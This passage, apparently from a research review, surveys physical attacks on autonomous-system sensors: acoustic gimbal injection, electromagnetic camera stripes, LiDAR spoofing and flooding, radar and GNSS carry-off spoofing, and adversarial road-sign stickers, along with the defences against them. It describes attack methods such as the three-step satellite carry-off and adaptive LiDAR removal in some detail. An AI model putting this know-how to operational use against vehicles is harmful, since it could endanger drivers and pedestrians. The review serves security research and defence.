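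The aliased signal oscillates, so it would normally turn the camera back and forth. Li and colleagues kept the camera turning mostly in one direction by shifting the timing of the sound by half a cycle whenever the motion began to reverse. This method also compensated for drift in the sampling clock. The researchers measured how the gimbals of two commercial drones responded, then simulated attacks on five tracking programs. The programs switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of the trials and lost both targets in another 18.6%. The programs almost never switched targets in ordinary flight or in simulated gusts.

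Trackers built to be more robust did not resist the attack. Those that recognize their target by its appearance switched targets more often than trackers that rely on motion, because after the view shifted they locked on to the other object instead of losing both. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second helped because the camera moved less between frames.

Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5% in physical tests on a commercial drone. This is strong evidence that the attack works on a real product, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The main scenario assumes that someone has secretly attached a sound-producing device and a motion sensor to the drone, perhaps during maintenance. In the flight tests, the sound source touched the drone. They also tested an attack without contact, but on a bench rather than in flight.

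### Electromagnetic injection into car cameras

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined how coloured stripes in camera images affect cars' vision models. Earlier work had shown that a device the size of a credit card could cause such stripes when placed near a car's camera. Liao and colleagues simulated the stripes because physical attacks on thousands of road scenes would have been expensive.

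They checked the simulation against 300 images from real attacks, made by re-photographing 100 pictures with a camera while injecting interference at three strengths. Across a range of object detectors, the real and simulated stripes reduced accuracy by similar amounts. The difference was not statistically significant, which supports the simulation but does not prove that the two are equivalent.

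The main experiment added the simulated stripes to driving images and tested three models on them. The table gives the results for one, A-YOLOM. The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts if its box overlaps the true box enough. The road score measures how well the model marks the area where a car can drive.

| Stripes in the image | Detection, city streets | Detection, highways | Drivable road, city streets |
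|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.902 |
| 1–6 | 0.739 | 0.622 | 0.880 |
| 7–12 | 0.530 | 0.379 | 0.834 |
| 13–20 | 0.348 | 0.240 | 0.780 |

Detection degraded far more than the marking of the road, perhaps because a few stripes can cover most of a distant car but only a small part of the road surface. The other two models showed the same pattern. These results come from running the models on single images. Liao and colleagues did not test whether a moving car would brake late or hit something.

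Electromagnetic signal injection can produce rainbow-like colours as well as stripes. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) produced these colours in images from CMOS chips, the type in most current cameras, and they also caused object detectors to make serious errors. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes a way to detect such interference.

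### Crude corruption and optimized signals

Xiao and colleagues point out that learned models can ignore noise and limited corruption, and that an injected voice command cannot easily pass a system that also checks who is speaking. The results for car cameras only partly fit this. A few randomly placed stripes lowered the detector's score on city streets by about a tenth, but many stripes lowered it by more than half.

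An attacker can make a false signal more effective by tailoring it to the model. The attacker adjusts the signal's properties, calculates or tests how each change affects the model's output, and keeps the changes that make the output worse. With access to the model's internals, or to a good substitute for the model, the attacker can calculate which change would worsen the output most. Otherwise the attacker has to search by trial and error. In 2021 the Poltergeist attack used such a search to find sound that disturbed a camera's stabilizer and blurred the image in ways that misled an object detector.

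*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) applies the approach to electromagnetic stripes. Its attack on software that tracks several objects at once adjusts the position and width of each simulated stripe. The number of stripes stays fixed to reflect the limits of a real transmitter. Simulation makes this optimization practical, but a physical attacker would still have to place each stripe accurately while the car moves and the picture changes.

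### Range, alignment and equipment

Xiao and colleagues compared what published attacks require in practice. The ranges below are the longest that researchers have demonstrated, not distances at which an attack works reliably.

| Attack | Demonstrated range | Main practical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | About 20 m | Longer range needs larger equipment |
| Sound at motion sensors | 7.7 m | The attacker must know the sensor's natural frequency |
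| Laser at microphones | 25 m or more | A steady beam on a small opening, usually from a tripod |
| Radio waves at sensor circuits | Often 1 m or less; over 10 m in one case | Precise aim, and equipment that can cost over $10,000 |
| Interference through cables | Over 10 m | A connection to the target's power or ground line |

More power extends the range, but it can also give the attacker away. Loudspeakers and air are slightly nonlinear, so very strong ultrasound produces audible sound before it reaches the microphone. Phased arrays and specially structured materials can instead concentrate the sound into a narrower beam, which is harder to keep on a moving target.

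A housing or a layer of foam can weaken sound before it reaches the sensor, and a metal enclosure can block radio waves. Mounting can also strengthen vibrations in ways that a test of the bare chip would not reveal. Developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors at certain places on a motherboard gave inaccurate readings because the whole system resonated there.

An injected signal adds to whatever the sensor is already measuring. A voice command is mixed with street noise, for example, and a false rotation signal with the real shaking of a drone in flight. An attack tuned in a quiet laboratory may therefore need more power outdoors.

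An attacker could avoid the problem of distance by using a sound source that the target already carries. *HEMA* includes a vehicle's own multimedia speaker among the possible sources, and researchers have shown that a device's speaker can play malicious audio to its own microphone. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a drone's motors might be made to disturb its motion sensors in the same way, but they present this as a question for research. The attacker would also need some control over the speaker or motors, and so would face the conventional problem of breaking into the device.

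## Spoofing LiDAR, radar and satellite navigation

LiDAR, radar and satellite receivers calculate distance from a signal's travel time. An attacker who sends the same kind of signal at the right moment can therefore change the measured distance. Defenders cannot filter out these in-band signals, so they look for features of timing, strength or direction that are hard for an attacker to copy.

### How LiDAR measures distance, and how a laser falsifies it

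A typical car LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and waits for the reflection. If the reflection arrives after a time *t*, the distance to the object is

*d = ct / 2*

where *c* is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The division by two accounts for the journey out and back. An echo from a pedestrian 25 metres away takes about 167 nanoseconds. A pulse arriving 100 nanoseconds later than that would add 15 metres and put her at 40 metres.

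The sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions. Each echo gives one point, and the points form a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. A detector then searches the point cloud for cars and people.

An attacker creates a false point by shining a laser of the right wavelength at the sensor while it is waiting for an echo. The light's arrival time determines how far away the point appears. The attacker cannot choose the point's direction, because the LiDAR assigns every echo to the direction it has just fired in. A convincing false car needs many points, each timed to within a few nanoseconds.

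The simplest method is to detect the LiDAR's pulse and immediately send one back. If the attacker is at distance *D*, the returned pulse reaches the LiDAR 2*D/c* after it fires, exactly when an echo from the attacker's own position would arrive. Any delay in the equipment makes the false object seem farther away, so this relay method cannot produce an object between the attacker and the car. To do that, the attacker must fire before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, which requires predicting when the LiDAR will send it (researchers call this synchronization).

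An attacker can remove a real object without any such prediction by flooding the receiver with pulses so rapidly that at least one arrives in every waiting period. The pulses are stronger than the true echoes, so the LiDAR records random distances, or distances so short that it discards them. The points that had outlined the pedestrian are now scattered or missing, and the detector finds no person-like shape.

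Flooding resembles jamming, but it also works as a hiding attack. It is easy to notice, but recovering the scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the flooded point cloud as nearly random noise, with no structure left for reconstructing the surroundings. It proposes using the full waveform instead, which is the sensor's record of all the light it received, from which it later picks out echoes.

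### From one sensor model to nine

According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), researchers demonstrated the relay method in 2015 and synchronized spoofing in 2017. The first synchronized attack produced only 10 false points, and later ones produced 60 and then 200. A car close ahead should return about 2,000 points, so the attackers had to find small patterns that a detector would mistake for a car. Nearly all the later experiments used the same sensor model, the Velodyne VLP-16.

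*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* used better optics and electronics to raise the number of false points on the VLP-16 to more than 6,000. The points were within about 10 cm of the intended distance in a single scan, and their positions varied by about 35 cm between scans. An attacker with this capability can reproduce the shape of a whole car and no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector.

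The study then turned to newer sensors, for a total of nine. Many of them have one of two features that manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other:

- *Timing randomization* varies the moment at which the LiDAR fires. An attacker who cannot predict that moment cannot place a point at a chosen distance.
- *Pulse fingerprinting* sends two pulses for each measurement, separated by an interval that changes. The receiver accepts only a pair of echoes with the same interval.

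The table shows the largest number of false points injected into seven of the sensors.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points | Could the attacker choose their arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomization | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | Timing randomization | 3,203 | No |
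| Intel RealSense L515 | Timing randomization | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomization | 28 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, the model used in most of the earlier work. Timing randomization scattered the false points but did not keep them out, as the result for the Horizon shows.

However, scattering is enough to hide an object. The flooding attack described above, which the study introduced as high-frequency removal, displaced about 5,000 points, enough to hide five cars. Timing randomization does not prevent this because the attacker does not need to know when the LiDAR fires. Pulse fingerprinting was much more effective, letting through only about 2% of the attack's pulses.

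That 2% came from chance matches. If the receiver tolerates a timing error of *T₁* and the attack pulses are *T₂* apart, the probability that some pair fits the fingerprint is roughly *T₁ / T₂*, capped at 1. More frequent pulses therefore match more often. Manufacturers cannot simply lengthen the fingerprint, because doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power and could harm people's eyes.

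### The 2025 tests on moving vehicles

Earlier experiments with these attacks had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres, so nobody had shown that they could work on a car at normal speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reached 60 km/h and 110 metres in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

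The researchers' main problem was aiming the laser, since an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. An ordinary camera could not find the small sensor on a car's roof even from 10 metres away. Because a LiDAR constantly emits infrared light, the researchers used an infrared camera to locate it and steer a motorized laser.

They also found a way around pulse fingerprinting. Faster pulses are more likely to match the fingerprint, but they overheat the laser and weaken it. Their attack, adaptive high-frequency removal, fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool in between. In stationary tests, it removed all the attacked points from a Hesai AT128 and 96% from a Hesai XT32, both of which use fingerprinting.

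In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, 10 metres from the laser. The team made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and higher speed did not make the attack less effective. The next table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h. The team used ordinary flooding against the Livox Horizon and the adaptive version against the AT128.

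| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The pedestrian stayed almost invisible to the Horizon until the car was within 20 metres. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car travelling at that speed and relying on this sensor alone would have detected the pedestrian too late to stop.

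The AT128 result is harder to interpret. The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres it made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker performance at short range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. But with such a poor detector, the test cannot show how well the attack would hide a pedestrian from a better detector at braking distance.

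The team also attacked an older Velodyne VLP-32c at 60 km/h, injecting a false wall of about 1,000 points at a distance of 20 to 30 metres. A few scans may be enough for this kind of attack, since the danger is a sudden stop.

In a separate experiment, the open-source driving software Autoware.ai controlled a small development vehicle fitted with a VLP-32c LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV, but under attack it drove into it. When the researchers injected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. They limited the speed to 5 km/h for the collision and 15 km/h for the wall, to protect the equipment and because the test road was short. The vehicle detected obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, using a fixed procedure rather than a learned model.

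Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR at high speed and caused a collision at low speed. They did not demonstrate a high-speed collision, but they consider one very likely feasible. The test conditions also favoured the attack, because the road was straight and flat, the researchers knew the height of the sensor, and no camera or radar could contradict the LiDAR. The aiming and laser system cost about $2,300, plus roughly $10,000 for laboratory equipment, some of which cheaper devices could replace.

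*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware hidden inside a LiDAR, still lists precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor as obstacles to spoofing from outside. The 2025 tests overcame much of the difficulty of aiming, but an attacker must still put equipment beside the road and keep it running as the car approaches.

Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own defences. Before publication, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies working on autonomous driving. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

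### Making a robot lose its place

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. A program for simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) compares each scan with earlier ones and looks for the movement that makes them line up. If the wall ahead appears a metre nearer than before, and everything else has shifted to match, the robot has probably moved a metre forward.

A false wall can disturb this calculation, but in cities and buildings the many real walls and corners usually outweigh it. In March 2026, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, described an attack intended for such places. It differs from earlier ones in two ways:

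1. The false wall is flat or L-shaped instead of curved. Matching errors on a curved wall pull the calculated position in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas those on a flat wall pull in the same direction.
2. The wall moves along the sensor's line of sight. SLAM programs pair up nearby points from successive scans and ignore pairs that are too far apart. A wall that moves almost as far as this limit between scans causes the largest error that the program will still accept.

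Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Nagata and colleagues added false points to recordings from a public dataset, with the attacker at 100 places along each of three routes, and ran three SLAM programs on the result. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. Their method succeeded in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. An earlier analysis they cite found that an error of just 0.29 metres may be enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road.

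They also attacked a real VLP-16 indoors, with a motion sensor attached to it, and report success rates of nearly 100% on all three programs. These rates come from running the software 100 times on each recording with different random settings. They therefore show that the programs fail consistently on the same corrupted data, not that 100 separate physical attacks succeeded. The method requires a LiDAR with a predictable scan, and Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that timing randomization or fingerprinting may limit it.

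Their proposed defence compares the LiDAR's account of the robot's movement with that of inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser does not affect. It calculates a score,

*D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂*

where *E₁* is the disagreement about direction, *E₂* the disagreement about speed, and *w₁* and *w₂* are weights. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores the SLAM position and navigates by its inertial sensors. After the attack it restarts SLAM from its estimated position.

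In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the check detected 97% of the errors it was supposed to find. The team did not test the check against the physical attack. It also has to be tuned in advance, which is difficult for a route nobody has examined. Inertial navigation is only a short-term substitute because its errors keep growing. An attacker who could also disturb the motion sensor with sound would weaken the comparison.

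### A LiDAR chip that checks its own echoes

Detecting a spoofing attack does not restore a pedestrian that the attack has removed from the LiDAR data. In October 2026, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues presented a chip intended to reject false pulses before they become points in that data (*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*).

It extends pulse fingerprinting with a second property. For each measurement, the LiDAR is meant to send two pulses with a random interval and a random ratio of strengths, such as 5 to 3. The receiver accepts a pair of echoes only if both values are close to those it sent:

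*|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ* and *|measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε*

Here *τ* and *ε* are small tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so their ratio in a true echo stays the same unless the receiver saturates. A flood of equally strong pulses may match the interval by chance but will usually have the wrong ratio.

Nonaka and colleagues built the chip and measured its range indoors at up to 120 metres for bright targets and about 50 metres for dark ones. They then attacked it with flooding while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. The LiDAR lost every point without the second check and kept 73% of them with it.

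The researchers used a real attack and real sensor data, but the chip did not carry out the check. Instead, they scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength test to the recordings afterwards. They have not yet shown the chip varying the strength of paired pulses and checking them as they arrive, and they did not test the method against the adaptive attack from 2025.

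The design also does not stop relayed pulses. An attacker who returns the LiDAR's own light preserves both the interval and the ratio, so the false echo has a valid fingerprint. As in the 2015 relay attack, the false object cannot appear nearer than the attacker. Nonaka and colleagues say that relaying would need an additional defence. Another type of LiDAR sends a continuous beam of changing frequency and is less sensitive to unrelated light, but its cost has kept it out of most cars.

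### False echoes in car radar

Car radar measures distance by the same delay but sends radio waves a few millimetres long. Most car radars transmit a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily, then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. If the frequency rises at a rate *S*, the difference between the two is

*f = S × 2d / c*

so the radar can calculate *d* from *f*. With a rise of 20 megahertz per microsecond, a pedestrian at 25 metres produces a difference of about 3.3 megahertz. The radar gets her speed from small changes between successive echoes.

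A spoofer imitates this wave with a chosen delay or frequency shift, and the radar reports an object at the corresponding distance. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes one attack that used an inexpensive copy of the radar chip to falsify distance, and another that falsified distance and speed together. If only the distance were falsified, the false car could easily be rejected because it would seem to get closer while its measured speed stayed at zero. The survey also covers proposed scenarios in which false echoes trigger emergency braking or mislead cruise control.

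Hiding a real object from radar is harder because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the attacker has to saturate the radar with a strong signal, which weakens with distance. Making an object appear to move requires a continuous series of false signals, and changing its apparent direction requires precise control of the angle. Attackers can also use passive tags made of specially structured material, which alter the reflected radar signal without transmitting anything. Ordinary cars use radar for automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection, so these attacks could affect many more vehicles than LiDAR spoofing.

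### Forged satellite signals and the gradual carry-off

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its distance from each satellite as *d = ct*, without dividing by two, because the signal travels only one way. A delay of 100 nanoseconds therefore adds 30 metres. The receiver's clock is not accurate enough to measure these times directly, so the receiver needs at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error.

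Satellite navigation signals are weak, which makes them easy to overpower. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs seen from more than 20,000 km away. Operators also publish the format of most civil signals so that any company can build a receiver, and the same information lets an attacker build a transmitter that imitates a satellite. Military signals use encryption to prevent this.

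A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, whereas a spoofed one reports a false position or time. A crude spoofer may produce an obvious jump, but a careful one can take over gradually, in what specialists call a *carry-off*:

1. The attacker works out where the target is and sends imitation signals that match the real ones at that place. At first they are too weak to have any effect.
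2. The attacker increases their strength until the receiver follows them instead. The position doesn't jump, because the real and false signals still agree.
3. The attacker slowly changes the timing of the false signals. The calculated position drifts away from the true one, and the receiver reports nothing unusual.

In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the satellite navigation of a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The instruments falsely showed the ship drifting off course, so the crew "corrected" its heading to a wrong one. An autopilot or a drone would make the same correction automatically. The attack is difficult because the attacker must know the target's position precisely and keep the fake signals aligned with the real ones as the target moves.

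A false satellite navigation signal can take over a vehicle's combined position estimate if the system gives more weight to the satellite receiver than to its other sensors. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also distort the objects the LiDAR reports, because some vehicles use satellite navigation to correct LiDAR scans for the vehicle's own motion.

### Interference on record in 2025 and 2026

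Attacks on satellite navigation, unlike those on LiDAR and radar, happen every day. The best records come from aviation. Benoit Figuet, whose website GPSWise tracks interference, told Hunt that it affects around 900 flights a day. The airline association IATA estimates that aircraft lost GPS 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (The Hitavada, *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern*, 2025).

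IATA also counts jamming and spoofing separately. Reported jamming incidents rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing incidents rose by 193%, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Some of the rise could reflect better reporting.

National figures usually combine jamming and spoofing:

- Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases in 2022, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025. From January to October 2026 it recorded 848, which was 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025, as bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026) reports.
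- Finland had 1,704 cases in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), which cites CNN. The monthly average rose from 142 to about 210.
- India had 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025. The aviation ministry gave this figure to Parliament, as reported in GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. Reporting became compulsory only at the start of that period, so the total says nothing about earlier years.

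Most of this interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, but it also affects airliners. Spoofing can move an aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles, change its clocks or set off a "pull up" warning at a safe altitude. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that he fears crews will become used to false warnings and stop trusting real ones. Some pilots switch the warnings off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises that the effects can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. The effects of most input attacks do not outlast the signal.

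Latvia's civil aviation agency says the interference does not endanger flights because aircraft have other means of navigation. A crash in the United States shows why that may not always hold, although its cause is still uncertain. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming (not spoofing) GPS in the area. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) warns that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the investigators' preliminary report does not establish how much it contributed.

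The causes of accidents at sea are just as hard to establish. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected GPS interference. A month later the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference in the region, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships.

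Drones are the main military target, but the public record on them is the least informative. Ukraine's air force, for example, often gives a single total for Russian drones "shot down or suppressed", which does not show how many went astray because of jamming or spoofing.

People commanded the aircraft and ships in these cases, assisted by conventional autopilots and instruments, so none of them was an AI-controlled system. Many long-range military drones follow stored coordinates, and only some use a learned model to recognize their target. The incidents show that satellite receivers are exposed in normal use, but not how an AI-controlled vehicle would respond. Such a vehicle would use similar signals, often without a pilot to notice that the position on the map is wrong.

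### Proving that a satellite signal is genuine

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began an operational authentication service for civil users in July 2025. Each satellite sends short codes along with its navigation message, which describes its orbit and clock. The satellite calculates these codes with a secret key, which it broadcasts only later. The receiver stores the message and its code, waits for the key, then uses it to check that the code matches the message. A forger cannot calculate a valid code in time because the satellite has not yet released the key.

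The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock. Otherwise an attacker could delay all the signals it receives until the key was public, then forge messages that seemed to arrive on time.

Authentication shows that Galileo produced the message, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. An attacker can record real signals and rebroadcast them with their valid codes. If all the signals are delayed equally, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna. To produce a different position, the attacker has to separate the satellites' signals and delay each by a different amount, which is harder. A receiver with a good independent clock can detect a long delay but may miss a very short one. Authentication also does not prevent jamming or protect a receiver that accepts unauthenticated signals from other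 systems.

A receiver can detect some replays by checking the direction the signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its false signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can estimate a signal's direction from tiny differences in when it reaches each antenna. Some antenna systems can also reduce their sensitivity in the attacker's direction, which helps against jamming too. Mondo lists antennas that filter out false signals, along with satellites in lower orbits, among the technologies the aviation industry is waiting for. Extra antennas add size, weight and cost, which is a particular problem for small drones. An attacker could also imitate some of the spread of real satellites by coordinating transmitters in different places.

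An inertial check compares the satellite position with the movement measured on board. It readily detects a sudden jump of several kilometres. A carry-off is harder to detect because inertial measurements drift and the check has to allow for that. A false position that moves away from the true one more slowly than the permitted drift will pass. Better inertial sensors allow a stricter check because they drift less, but they cost more.

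The remaining option is to navigate without satellites. Airline crews can use inertial systems, radar and ground-based radio transmitters, and the FAA advises them to compare satellite positions with these sources. An unmanned vehicle could match camera images or LiDAR scans against a stored map. However, open water has few landmarks for a camera to record, and fog or darkness may hide landmarks elsewhere. *D-SLAMSpoof* demonstrated that someone with a laser can falsify the walls that a robot detects with LiDAR and uses to calculate its position.

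## Objects and patterns that mislead perception models

An attacker can create an adversarial example by altering the scene instead of falsifying a measurement. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may keep a perception model from detecting it, even though a person can still read it easily.

Dirt or graffiti can confuse a model by accident, but an attacker can use standard optimization methods to find alterations that mislead it.

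### Searching for the most damaging change

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. If *x* is the image, *y* the right answer and *f* the model, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

*maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i*

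The limit *ε* keeps each pixel close to its original value, so that a person is unlikely to notice the difference.

The search usually relies on the *gradient*. For every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Testing the pixels one at a time would take a million runs of the model for a million pixels, but the software that trains neural networks can calculate the whole gradient at once. The attacker then repeats four steps:

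1. Run the model on the image and calculate the gradient.
2. Brighten the pixels where that raises the loss, and darken the others, by a small amount.
3. Trim any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Start again from the altered image.

Tiny pixel changes can have a large effect because they all push the model's score in the same direction. Suppose changing one pixel by one brightness level moves the score by 0.0001. Changing 100,000 pixels by one level each, all in the harmful direction, then moves the score by 10. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out.

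Invisible changes are of little use on a road sign because dirt and distance would mask them. An adversarial patch can instead use colours as strong as the attacker likes, but only within a limited area, such as part of the sign.

The attacker also chooses which error to maximize. A hiding attack lowers the model's confidence that an object is present, and an appearing attack raises its confidence in an object that is absent. For a model that moves a robot arm, the error could be how far the arm is from its correct position. Groundswell, an attack by Lichen Xia and colleagues, instead aims to slow the model down. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), a vehicle-security conference programme, it adds phantom objects for the software to process while leaving the real detections in place. The resulting delays exceeded the limits for real-time operation.

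Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights. Attackers who lack them have to rely on a transfer attack or on trial and error.

### One pattern for many views

A pattern optimized for one photograph often stops working once someone prints it and puts it outdoors. As a car approaches a sign, the sign takes up more of the camera image and the viewing angle changes. Sunlight and shadow alter the pattern's colours, which the printer may not have reproduced accurately.

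*Expectation over transformation* addresses this by optimizing a single pattern over many possible views:

*maximize the average of L(f(t(x, δ)), y) over random transformations t*

Each transformation *t* simulates one view, for example from 20 metres away, slightly to the left, in shade. At every step the attacker draws a batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each and uses the average gradient to change the pattern. Details that help fool the model in only one view tend to disappear. The resulting pattern is usually coarser and more conspicuous than an alteration made for a single image.

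In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used this kind of optimization to design stickers that kept an object detector from recognizing a stop sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack, called RP2, succeeded 63.5% of the time against the detector it was designed for, but only 18.9% of the time against another. The press widely covered sticker attacks on road signs as a threat to self-driving cars, although the RP2 experiments did not include a commercial car.

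### Testing the stickers on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on four commercially available car models. Earlier studies of commercial systems had each used one car model and tried each attack once.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. An agreement with the manufacturers prevents the researchers from revealing which four, or which result belongs to which car. Car 1 recognized only stop signs, car 2 recognized both stop signs and speed limits, and cars 3 and 4 recognized only speed limits.

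The team selected RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from their developers. The rebuilt versions came close to or exceeded the published success rates on the original models. The team then optimized each attack on two substitute detectors of different designs, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two substitutes and five recognition functions across the four cars gave 30 combinations.

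The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and approached at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign it was supposed to recognize.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
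|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | Failed | Succeeded when prepared on Faster R-CNN | Failed |
| SIB | 46.1% | Failed | Succeeded when prepared on YOLOv5 | Failed |
| FTE | 89.8% | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The stickers worked in only 2 of the 30 combinations, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But both successful attacks were on car 2 and worked in all three runs, so its stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable to them than the research models had been. Wang and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older model design.

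Each combination was tested only three times, and a sticker that worked half the time would fail all three tests in one case out of eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all five brands and assumes that one model represents every car its maker sells. The tests measured what the cars displayed and did not check whether they would have braked.

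### Spatial memorization

A design feature that Wang and colleagues call *spatial memorization* may explain part of the gap between research models and commercial cars. When a car with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for no more than about three seconds after losing it.

The researchers discovered this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hiding it, waiting up to 60 seconds, and then driving the car past the place where the sign had been. In every run, Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted as if the sign were there. Car 1 no longer reacted after 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested.

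With spatial memorization, a single correct detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack, and a single false detection is enough for an appearing attack to succeed. Suppose the car has *n* moments at which it could detect the sign, and the attack works at each one independently with probability *p*. Then

*hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ*

*appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a hiding attack must work at every one of 20 independent moments and has a 90% chance at each, it succeeds overall only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An appearing attack that needs to work only once in those 20 moments succeeds 88% of the time, even with a 10% chance at each (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

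Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because successive camera frames are nearly identical and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If each attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all of them, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, as at a single moment. Real results should lie between this case and full independence. For equal *p*, though, hiding is never easier than appearing under the independent model, because *pⁿ* is at most *p* and 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* is at least *p*.

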